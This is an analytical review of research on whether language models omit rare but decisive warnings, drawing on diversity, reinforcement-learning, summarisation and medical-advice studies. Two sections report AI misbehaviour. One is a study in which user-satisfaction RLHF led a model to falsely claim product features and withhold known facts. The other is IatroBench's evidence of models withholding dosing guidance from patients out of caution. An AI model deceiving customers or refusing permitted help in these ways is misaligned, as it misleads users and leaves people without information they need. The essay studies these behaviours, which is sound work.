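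Asking for a complete list without probabilities may work equally well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two prompts on simple questions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the coverage score after 100 answers was 93.8% with probabilities and 92.4% without them. For GPT-4o, it was 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without them.

A patient could similarly ask for every condition that makes ciprofloxacin risky. This would probably help, but a list ordered by how often each item appears in text would put myasthenia gravis well below the common side effects. Zhang and colleagues can limit the request to improbable answers, such as those with probabilities below 10%, but many improbable answers are unimportant. The prompt would need to ask for the risks in order of expected harm.

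### Whether different models give the same answers

If every model omits the same warning, asking another model won't reveal it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

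These numbers look less extreme next to a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues mentioned that answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So models seem to repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request in a similar style.

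Neither study shows how varied people's answers would be. In the re-analysis, 80.5% of 750 metaphors compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. The original study also compared finished models with one another, so it doesn't show whether tuning made them similar.

The two groups also disagree about remedies. Jiang and colleagues found that the special sampling method left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a version of the Jiang paper that calls for solutions in training, but another version describes sampling methods as an important part of the solution and the baseline as unmatched. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. With the strongest rewordings, the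 most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. A prompt can weaken the dominant answer, but part of the apparent gain in variety may be new wording for the same ideas.

### Describing a distribution without following it

A tuned model may be able to describe a range of answers that it almost never gives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose the first of two options 70% of the time and the second 30%. It chose the first in all 200 attempts. When asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

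Each model's error is the share of probability it put in the wrong place, which is 0.3 in this example. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.03 for describing and at least 0.43 for choosing, whatever the wording. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompt states the distribution, so the model can describe it by doing little more than repeating the prompt. In a harder test, which used 100 questions from real opinion surveys, the model had to supply the distribution itself. The error was 0.22 when it described the public's answers and 0.46 when it simulated respondents one at a time.

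Jang and colleagues also compared pretrained models with their tuned versions.

| Model | Error when pretrained | Error when tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

RLHF cannot be the only cause of the higher error, since this Mistral model's developers say they tuned it only with supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo-2, the error rose with each stage of tuning, from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after direct preference optimization and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. But further training does not always raise the error. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining, mostly on code, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the original's.

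This suggests that repeating a question may do little to elicit a warning. A model might correctly estimate how many patients a drug puts at risk and still omit the risk from every ordinary answer. Asking the model to list groups of patients and their risks would be a better second question.

Fine-tuned models can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers from a model match or resemble each other, and divided this by the same figure for people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's, and one below 1 means they vary more. For four small tuned models, the ratios on programming problems ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and three of the four had ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on surveys. Further supervised fine-tuning on people's answers brought ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1.

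Whether fine-tuning narrows a model's answers depends on the data. But matching the variety of human answers is a better goal for a simulated survey than for medical advice, where an important warning should appear every time.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A large part of training is now reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The reward is usually 1 for any correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to alternative solutions. They built problems with many correct answers and a program that recognises which one a model has given. In one task, the model colours the points of a network so that connected points have different colours.

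Qwen2.5-3B used a narrower range of correct solutions after training in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training methods and five kinds of problem. The number of Python problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. Leading models also give very uniform answers. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured the network correctly in all eight attempts at each of 128 problems, but found an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Without earlier versions of the model, we can't tell how much of this uniformity came from reinforcement learning.

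The narrowing happens although the reward does not favour any correct answer over another. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives how the odds between two answers change in a simplified model of training without a KL penalty. For two correct answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, rewards of 1 and 0 reduce its equation to

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂) × share of answers that are wrong

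Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 40%, another has 10%, and the remaining 50% goes to wrong answers. The first answer then pulls ahead at a rate of 0.15, because the model tries it more often and so reinforces it more often. If the gap between the two correct answers stays the same but only 1% of answers are wrong, the rate falls to 0.003. In this case, the collapse slows greatly once the model makes few mistakes, and chance may matter more after that, although the paper calls the collapse inevitable.

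Suppose a checker accepts a medical answer whether or not it contains the warning. If answers without the warning are more common at the start, training will tend to make them even more common. A checker that requires the warning would have the opposite effect, so this kind of training could also make warnings reliable.

Two corrections might help. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally, which increased both accuracy and variety. The other paper divides the reward for an answer by how often the answer appears in the current sample. To protect a warning, both methods would have to treat answers with and without it as different solutions.

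### Variety is a poor guide to warnings

Suppose a share q of a model's answers contains a warning. The chance that exactly one of two answers has it is 2q(1 − q), which is 18% if q is 10%. This chance falls to zero if tuning removes the warning from every answer or adds it to every answer, so a value of zero could mean either the worst or the best result for the reader.

The diversity measure also changes little when a rare warning disappears. It falls by only two percentage points if the warning had appeared in 1% of answers. Poems and survey responses, which some studies use, may contain no decision-critical facts to lose. The diversity results are therefore only weak evidence that tuning removes warnings.

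The shop experiment is more relevant because it measures whether a model reports something the user needs to know. Liang and colleagues gave a model information about a product and had it help a customer who wanted a particular feature. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

When the product lacked the feature, the model correctly said so 61.9% of the time before RLHF and 25.8% afterwards, while false claims that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the model had no information about the feature, the share of answers that said so fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it had not become confused about the facts, so it seems to have been withholding them.

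The result shows that preference tuning can suppress an unwelcome fact, at least when the reward depends on pleasing the customer immediately, but not that it usually does. The model is small and old, the missing feature is not a rare fact, and most of the change was a rise in false statements rather than omissions. A reward based on how satisfied customers were after using the product might have discouraged the false statements.

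Liang and colleagues also report that RLHF made models more likely to mislead with true statements, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns but leaves out its high risk. This is closer to omitting a drug warning. However, another language model judged which statements were misleading, and human raters agreed only slightly on such judgements.

### What raters and reward models prefer

The evidence on length mostly suggests that raters and reward models don't prefer short answers. The length a warning adds may therefore not count against it in tuning, and listing the risks could even help. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), models that judge answers preferred the wordier version of an answer in 60.1% of pairs and the version formatted as a list in 89.5%. Tuning might still remove warnings if raters or reward models prefer confident answers.

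Vagueness may be a bigger problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared specific answers with versions that made many general claims, and the reward models' preferences differed from those of most human raters in more than half of the cases. Such a reward model could score "tell your doctor about any medical conditions" higher than a specific warning about myasthenia gravis. The test questions were mostly about language-processing research, though, so the result might be different for medical answers.

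Reward models may also penalise expressions of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with phrases that stress certainty and −1.86 for statements with hedges. Human raters also disliked hedges, but did not favour phrases that stress certainty. If a reward model treats "may" as a hedge, it would give "may worsen muscle weakness" a lower score than "worsens muscle weakness", although the evidence on ciprofloxacin supports only the wording with "may". Tuning could therefore lead a model to overstate a warning as well as to omit one.

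Some penalties on hedging are harmless. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward system for clinical counselling that gained a penalty for self-protective disclaimers before an observation, such as "My hunch". A reply can drop these disclaimers and keep all its warnings, but a reward model that applied the penalty too broadly might also discourage real warnings.

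Comparing answers in pairs can also hide a missing warning from raters. If 10% of a model's answers include the warning, neither answer has it in 81% of random pairs. If 1% do, neither has it in 98%. A rater who sees such a pair can't tell that the warning is missing unless they already know about the danger. *IatroBench* (2026) suggests a related imbalance in safety training, which may penalize harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all.

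Language models that act as judges have trouble detecting omissions even when they have the source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Judges with access to the transcript scored the flawed copy below the original in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%. Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as errors.

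These tests evaluated judges that check finished notes, not reward models in training. But if a developer used such a judge to supply the reward, the bonus for including a warning (b in the earlier formula) could be close to zero. Typicality bias or chance could then determine whether the tuned model included the warning.

The choice of judge also affects how safe a model appears. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) withheld half of a user's last message and counted how often models answered confidently anyway. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the rate was 6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 14% for GPT-5.5 itself and 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These rates changed with other judges. Researchers who compare warnings before and after tuning with a single automated judge could therefore mistake that judge's scoring tendencies for an effect of tuning.

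Changing the judge's task helps more than rewording its instructions. When Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, it detected more omissions. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete ones, while another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions missed most omissions, and they did badly when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

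## What summaries leave out

If a model answers a question about ciprofloxacin from memory and omits the danger to people with myasthenia gravis, it may never have learned about that danger. A summary is a cleaner test because the evidence is in the text the model was given. Lack of access can't explain why a decisive fact is missing from the summary, though the model may still lack the background knowledge needed to identify the fact as important.

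A summary has to leave out most of its source, so researchers need a standard for what it should keep. They have used the original wording, expert summaries, checklists and clinicians' judgement. By each of these standards, models often leave out important information, and omissions usually outnumber false statements. Whether rarity causes these omissions is much less clear, because the rare facts in these studies also tend to come late in a long text or look like minor details.

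### Dropped qualifiers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether summaries drop the details that limit a finding. Ten models produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 600 summaries of full medical articles. One abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the doses, the duration and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

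The researchers counted a text as generalised if any claim about its results described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% met this definition. When the models were simply asked for a summary, 46% of DeepSeek's summaries, 65% of ChatGPT-4o's and 89% of LLaMA 3.3's met it. *Generics in science communication* suggests that models may generalise because they overrate the credibility of unqualified claims.

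Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries of the 100 full articles, written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'. If 30% of the expert summaries had such a conclusion, for example, 68% of the models' would, making it a little over twice as common, not five times. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they generalised, but the experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might do worse.

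Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds that their summaries would contain a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's rate on medical abstracts rose from 46% to 87%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds of a generalised conclusion were 2.3 times those of the originals, which fell just short of significance, while ChatGPT-4.5's were 2.4 times, which was barely significant.

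These results probably overstate how much evidence the summaries lost. A summary that changes "lowered" to "lowers" counts as generalised even if it keeps every qualifier. In all eight combinations of the four older models and the prompts, the number of summaries that introduced a generalisation equals the number that changed from past to present tense. The measure seems to depend mostly on tense. Describing a trial in the present tense usually isn't dangerous in the way that omitting "in patients with normal kidney function" could be.

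### Mixed evidence and false consensus

No one appears to have repeated this study on newer models. The closest recent test is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), in which seven systems searched for sources and wrote long reports. For each conclusion, one automated agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge then scored from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, where 3 or more meant it was materially misleading.

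About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, as did about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. So recent models still overstate mixed evidence, and here Claude did worse than GPT. Summaries of a fixed text are a cleaner test than these reports, because a model writing a report can cite pages it hasn't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. An agent told to look for contrary evidence may also find minor reservations that a careful human author would leave out.

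*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models summarise film reviews. Critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect, such as the plot, in about 40% of the films. GPT-4.1 rated how well each summary preserved the contrast between opinions on a scale from 1 to 10. When the models combined the reviews directly, the average score was 1.2 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 3.3 for one with 8 billion and 6.7 for GPT-5.

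The researchers then separated weighing the opinions from writing the summary. A larger model extracted each critic's view of seven aspects, a program merged the views into one set of ratings, and the summarising model only had to put the ratings into words. This raised the Llama models' scores to 6.4 and 6.8 but lowered GPT-5's to 5.1, so the method mainly helps models that are bad at weighing opinions.

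Merging can still lose a lone dissenting view. The program picks the ratings that disagree least with the individual views, and the result depends on how it combines the disagreements. Suppose nineteen reports call a drug safe and one calls it dangerous. If the program minimises total disagreement, it picks "safe", which conflicts with only one report, and the dissent disappears. If it minimises the largest disagreement with any single report, "safe" and "dangerous" tie, and averaging them makes the evidence look evenly split. A summary of film reviews can reasonably reflect how many critics hold each view, but a drug warning can be worth including even when most reports contradict it.

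Published abstracts may also be losing some of their caution before anyone summarises them. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedges such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed about as frequent. This fits with models removing hedges, but authors' habits could have changed for other reasons.

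### Rare items in long legal files

The clearest evidence on rare items comes from law. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise the case files of 100 US civil rights cases, with each case's files totalling about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They used a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement, to compare the results with summaries that legal experts had spent one to four hours writing. The prompt defined the checklist items, so the models had some indication that settlements mattered.

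Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. About 67% of the checklist information in its summaries matched the experts' summaries, but it included only 55% of the information in theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.97 for the filing date and between 0.00 and 0.12 for the three items about settlements. The top five models all scored below 0.2 on settlements, related cases and court monitoring of an outcome.

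Settlement terms appeared in only 8 of the 100 cases. In those files, the terms are mentioned rarely, usually near the end, while the parties' names recur throughout. Gemini's summaries left out some or all of the settlement terms in all eight cases. Eight is a small sample, though. A model with a 30% chance of reporting the terms fully in each case would still have about a 6% chance of failing in all eight.

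Dou and colleagues then had a model read each file in order, in chunks of 16,000 tokens, and update a checklist, with a separate question for each item. On average, this method recovered 28.2 percentage points more of the experts' information than the top five models' summaries did. The gain averaged 34.5 points across settlements (36.6), related cases (45.9) and monitoring (20.9). It averaged 25.1 points across the other six groups of items, which include basic facts about the case, so most of the improvement was not specific to rare items.

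The comparison also changes the output as well as the way of reading, since a list has no length limit and a summary has to be selective. On the longest cases, the leading models other than GPT-5 typically wrote 500 to 800 words, while the experts averaged about 1,200. Some settlements may have been missing because the summaries were too short. To isolate the effect of reading in chunks, the researchers would have to turn the finished list into a summary of the usual length.

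Chunk-by-chunk reading also added false information, because the model tended to leave wrong entries on the list after making them. The best chunk-by-chunk version scored 38.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both omissions and false entries, while GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 when it read the whole file at once and answered a separate question about each item. The extra false entries might be acceptable if a lawyer checks the list, but not if the client relies on it directly.

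When a file exceeded a model's limit, the researchers removed text from the end of each document, where settlement terms usually appear, so some models may have omitted terms they were never given. Gemini 2.5 Pro could read every file in full, so its omissions are better evidence of what a model leaves out when it has the whole text.

### Rarity, position and importance

A summary could omit a settlement clause because the file mentions it only once, because it comes at an unfavourable point in a long text, or because the model treats settlements as unimportant. Few cases settle, but this cannot directly mislead a model that reads one case at a time. It could affect the model through training, if most of the legal summaries it learned from were of cases without a settlement. An experiment could move the clause to the front of the file, or repeat it, and check whether the summary then includes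 it. *GAVEL* does neither, so the low settlement scores it reports could have any of these causes.

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, tested eight open models with up to 14 billion parameters on Canadian legal opinions and computer graphics articles. Sentences that contain arguments make up 8% of the text in the opinions and 74% in the articles. The best model's summaries covered about 72% of the important arguments in the opinions and 80% in the articles. This suggests that information is harder to pick out when it is sparse, but the two kinds of text differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

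Human summaries covered 98% of the important arguments in the opinions, but this is an unfair target because those same summaries seem to have determined which arguments counted as important. For the articles, where annotators rated the importance of each sentence separately, human summaries covered 84%, four points more than the best model.

The models also covered an opinion less well when its important arguments came later, but the correlations were weak, explaining at most 14% of the variation. A simple correlation could miss part of the effect, since the models drew mostly on the beginning and end of the text. The models covered a court's conclusions better than the legal issues or the court's reasons, even when Elaraby and Litman compared arguments of similar length or in similar positions. A model that omits an unusual reason for a decision may therefore do so partly because models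 cover reasons less well, rather than because the reason is unusual.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) provide stronger evidence on the effect of position in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates. Another model then extracted everything each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers measured how closely this matched the original speech. Claude models represented early speakers best, while two small open models favoured late ones and often left out the middle of the debate entirely. GPT-5 was the least affected by speaking order.

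Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this bias. Summarising each speech separately, combining the results by theme, and then writing the final summary helped. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers' fitted equation implies that this method raises a middle speaker's score from 0.17 to 0.26 and lowers the first speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38. The method therefore shifts attention away from the first speaker as well as recovering lost material. Part of the bias may reflect importance, since speaking order in a parliament is not random and early speakers may have had more important things to say. But different models favoured opposite ends of the same debates, so importance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

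### Omissions from medical records

Hospitals already use language models to summarise patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 invented statements in 147 such summaries (Kahl and colleagues, 2026). Omissions are harder to detect than invented statements because a checker has to read the whole record and decide what belonged in the summary.

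*OmitEHR* uses clinicians' past summaries to learn which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 hospital admissions and labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the clinician's summary reflected it. They then trained a small model to predict these labels for new patients. The system takes the 100 sentences a clinician would most likely have included, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. The system lists the uncovered sentences as possible omissions.

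Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.8. When a language model judged importance instead, the averages were 3.3 and 0.7. For 24 of the 25 summaries, *OmitEHR* found at least one omission that both clinicians considered meaningful. The reviewers had no decoy candidates to reject, so they may have confirmed too many. The review did not measure how many omissions the system missed or how much the clinicians' own summaries left out.

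The training data also show that repetition is a poor guide to importance. Suppose a clinician's summary reflects only one of two sentences from a patient's notes. Choosing the sentence that recurs more often identifies the right one 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Choosing by position is right 54% of the time, and the trained model is right 83% of the time. A summariser that favoured repeated statements would therefore select quite different information from a clinician.

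*OmitEHR* could also miss rare but important details, because it estimates how likely a clinician is to include a sentence, not how much harm would follow from leaving it out. If only a few of the 5,000 patients had myasthenia gravis, the system has had little chance to learn that a passing mention of the disease matters.

A summary can also contradict its source. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested daily summaries of sensor readings from people with dementia. One patient had a systolic blood pressure of 177, above the study's limit of 140, but the summary read "Blood pressure remained within normal limits." The table shows how many abnormal readings some of the models reported, and another language model's ratings of how clear their writing was.

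| Input | Model | Abnormal readings reported | Clarity, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 4.00 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma-3-27B | 2.1% | 1.44 |
| Statistics and normal ranges | Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 4.00 |
| Statistics and normal ranges | Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 1.79 |
| Graphs and normal ranges | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45.7% | 2.71 |

Llama's summaries were equally clear whether they reported a third of the abnormal readings or none, so a reader could not have judged their completeness from the writing. The test design partly explains the near-zero scores in the first two rows. The prompt with raw numbers did not give the normal ranges, and a summary had to call a reading abnormal to get credit for it. The prompt with graphs supplied both the ranges and the exact wording used for scoring. The blood pressure error is still serious, but it may have come from difficulty with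 long lists of numbers rather than a tendency to neglect rare events.

Human experts leave things out too. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared answers to 75 questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did not invent or distort anything, but they often omitted information that the experts had included, and the models tended to omit the same things. But in 62 of the 75 cases, GPT-5 included information that the experts' answer lacked. Some of this information may have been unimportant, but an expert's answer is not a complete list of what matters.

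### Counting omissions by their consequences

Most of these studies do not weight an omission by the harm it could cause. Shukla and colleagues count a heart rate of 91, just above their limit of 90, the same as a blood pressure of 177. In *GAVEL*, a checklist item with many values counts more toward the total score, so a long list of court filings can outweigh the terms of a settlement. *OmitEHR* leaves the clinicians who review its candidates to judge the consequences.

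Lin and colleagues describe two methods that do assign weights. In CARE (Bedi and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates the clinical importance of each sentence in the source, although such ratings often differ from physicians' ratings. MED-OMIT (Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) weights a missing fact by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. This is closer to measuring whether evidence is decision-critical, but it would undervalue some warnings. If a patient with a bladder infection also has myasthenia gravis, leaving that disease out of the summary might not change the diagnosis of the infection, but it could lead a doctor to prescribe ciprofloxacin, which can worsen myasthenia gravis.

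## What tests of medical advice show

Medical advice has no source to check it against, as a summary does, so researchers have to decide what a good answer would contain. Some recent studies also rate how much harm a missing item could do. The most detailed of these finds that most of the severe errors in models' advice are omissions. Others find that chatbots often tell people to seek care sooner than they need it. Most of these failures seem to have little to do with how rare a fact or an illness is.

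### Severe errors in specialist consultations

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties. Eight language models suggested actions for each case, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and the researchers merged these into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated every option from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians considered the potential harm severe.

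The latest version, from 2026, covers 20 general language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. The systems made at least one severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Every system did better than recommending nothing, which would have led to a severe error in 37% of cases, but this is a weak comparison because these patients already had a doctor. Several of the clinical tools did better than the leading general models. This may be because they consult medical sources, but their developers had probably also given them detailed instructions about medical advice.

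Figures from the first version, released in late 2025, are still quoted. That version tested 31 models, found severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases and attributed 76.6% of severe errors to omission. *IatroBench*, another medical test, gives 76.6% as the share of all errors that were omissions, but omissions made up only 50.2% of harmful errors when milder ones were included.

The first version also included a baseline program that picked actions at random. Omissions made up 63.9% of its severe errors, presumably because anyone who recommends only a few of the many possible actions will miss most of the important ones. The models' share of 76.6% was therefore only about 13 points above chance.

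The current share may be somewhat too high as well. Wu and colleagues found that the automated grader, which compares each answer with the list of options, often counts an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions were about counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a specialist's advice. Still, the grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, so it is probably not badly wrong.

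Doctors leave things out too. In the first version, the best model scored 9.7 points higher for safety than ten physicians working without AI, while the physicians scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. For the latest version, 101 physicians in a randomized trial each wrote plans for six cases. They used ordinary references for two cases, had access to GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use any resource for the remaining two.

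AI assistance improved the physicians' plans, although many physicians hardly used it. GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician left out. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved. A physician can therefore leave a decisive fact out of a patient's treatment even when the model's answer includes it.

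### Advice for patients and for doctors

The NOHARM results do not show whether a model that omits an important action lacked the knowledge or withheld it. *IatroBench*, by the physician David Gringras, investigates this by presenting similar cases as a question from a patient and as a consultation from a doctor. It has 60 scenarios, 44 of which form 22 such pairs. Omission scores run from 0, for an answer that gives the person a workable way forward, to 4, for one that does not engage with the problem at all.

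Claude Opus 4.6 graded 785 sampled answers using a checklist for each scenario. Across five models, omission scores averaged 0.38 points higher for patients than for doctors. With a separate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the gap was 0.22. Gringras excluded a sixth model, GPT-5.2, because it returned nothing for a third of the doctors' questions, possibly because it reached the limit on answer length.

In one pair of questions, a patient who has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for years is about to run out and cannot see a psychiatrist for weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded answers to a psychiatrist and in none of the five to the patient. It did warn the patient about stopping suddenly, list danger signs and suggest several ways to get an emergency prescription.

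Forgetting cannot explain this difference, because the model produced the schedule for one person and openly refused to give it to another. Supplying more documents would therefore not help. An open refusal is also less dangerous than a silent omission, since the patient knows that something is missing and can look for it elsewhere. The refusal may not have been a mistake, because the benchmark's reference answer treats a reduction over the remaining days as an incomplete emergency measure, and no guideline supports that schedule.

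In other pairs, a doctor's technical wording might help a model recall more. *IatroBench* has some evidence against this explanation. Before the test, Gringras marked which actions were likely to conflict with safety training, such as giving a dose schedule, and which were not, such as confirming that stopping suddenly is dangerous. Models included the conflicting actions 68.9% of the time for patients and 82.0% for doctors. For the other actions, the rates were 71.2% and 72.9%. Better recall should have improved the rates for both kinds of action. However, this analysis covers only eight pairs, and when each pair counts once, the contrast could be due to chance.

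It is also unclear which models withhold the most. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own answers, the gap was 0.65, but when Gemini 3 Flash judged them, it was 0.06. In Gemini's scores, most of the overall gap came from Llama 4 Maverick, which also did badly with doctors. With two other judges, the average gaps were 0.16 and 0.07, neither clearly different from zero. Gringras had predicted larger gaps in models with more safety training but found no such pattern among the five models, which are too few to rule it out.

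These figures don't estimate how often models withhold information in ordinary use, because Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models during early trials, apart from six controls where caution was the right response. The two versions of each pair also differ in their wording and in at least one clinical detail, so who is asking doesn't fully explain the gap. One physician wrote all the scenarios and reference answers.

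### What counts as an omission

The two scoring methods in *IatroBench* disagreed about most omissions. Of the 551 answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 found some harm from omission, Gemini 3 Flash rated 477 (86.6%) as having none. Fox and colleagues similarly found that automated judges overlook facts missing from medical notes, but in *IatroBench* the scoring rules caused much of the disagreement.

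Gemini 3 Flash scored answers under a rule that capped the score at 1 if an answer offered at least one concrete step the person could take. A refusal that sends the person to an emergency department usually meets that condition. Claude Opus 4.6 had no such cap and scored answers by the checklist items they left out. When Gringras and another physician scored 100 answers under the capped rule, each agreed with Gemini 3 Flash at least about as closely as the two physicians agreed with each other. A better judge using the same rule would probably not have changed the result much.

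The disagreement was also smaller than the 86.6% suggests. The two methods differed by more than one point on only about 154 of the 767 answers they both scored, so at least two-thirds of the 477 disagreements were between scores of 0 and 1.

Neither rule is right for every patient. A referral to an emergency department may be all that the person with ten days of alprazolam left needs, but it leaves them without a plan if they can't get there. A fair score would have to account for what the person can do, and a short message often doesn't include that information.

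### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

Triage means deciding how soon someone needs care. Under-triage means recommending care later than someone needs it, and over-triage means recommending it sooner. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for consumers, shortly after its release in January 2026 (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using the tool daily within weeks of its release (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026).

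Researchers tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases, which they made by writing 30 scenarios both with and without measurements such as blood tests. Each case had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race or gender, added an obstacle to getting care, or added a comment such as someone playing down the symptoms. In each of its 960 answers, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department now. Its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies and too urgent in 65% of the cases that people could safely monitor at home.

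The 52% miss rate comes from 33 misses in 64 answers, which covered only four of the 60 cases. Two of the four describe the same asthma attack and account for 28 of the misses. The other two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and account for five. Sixteen variants of one case are also much less informative than sixteen different emergencies. In a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 answers. Combining the two sets would give a miss rate of 17%.

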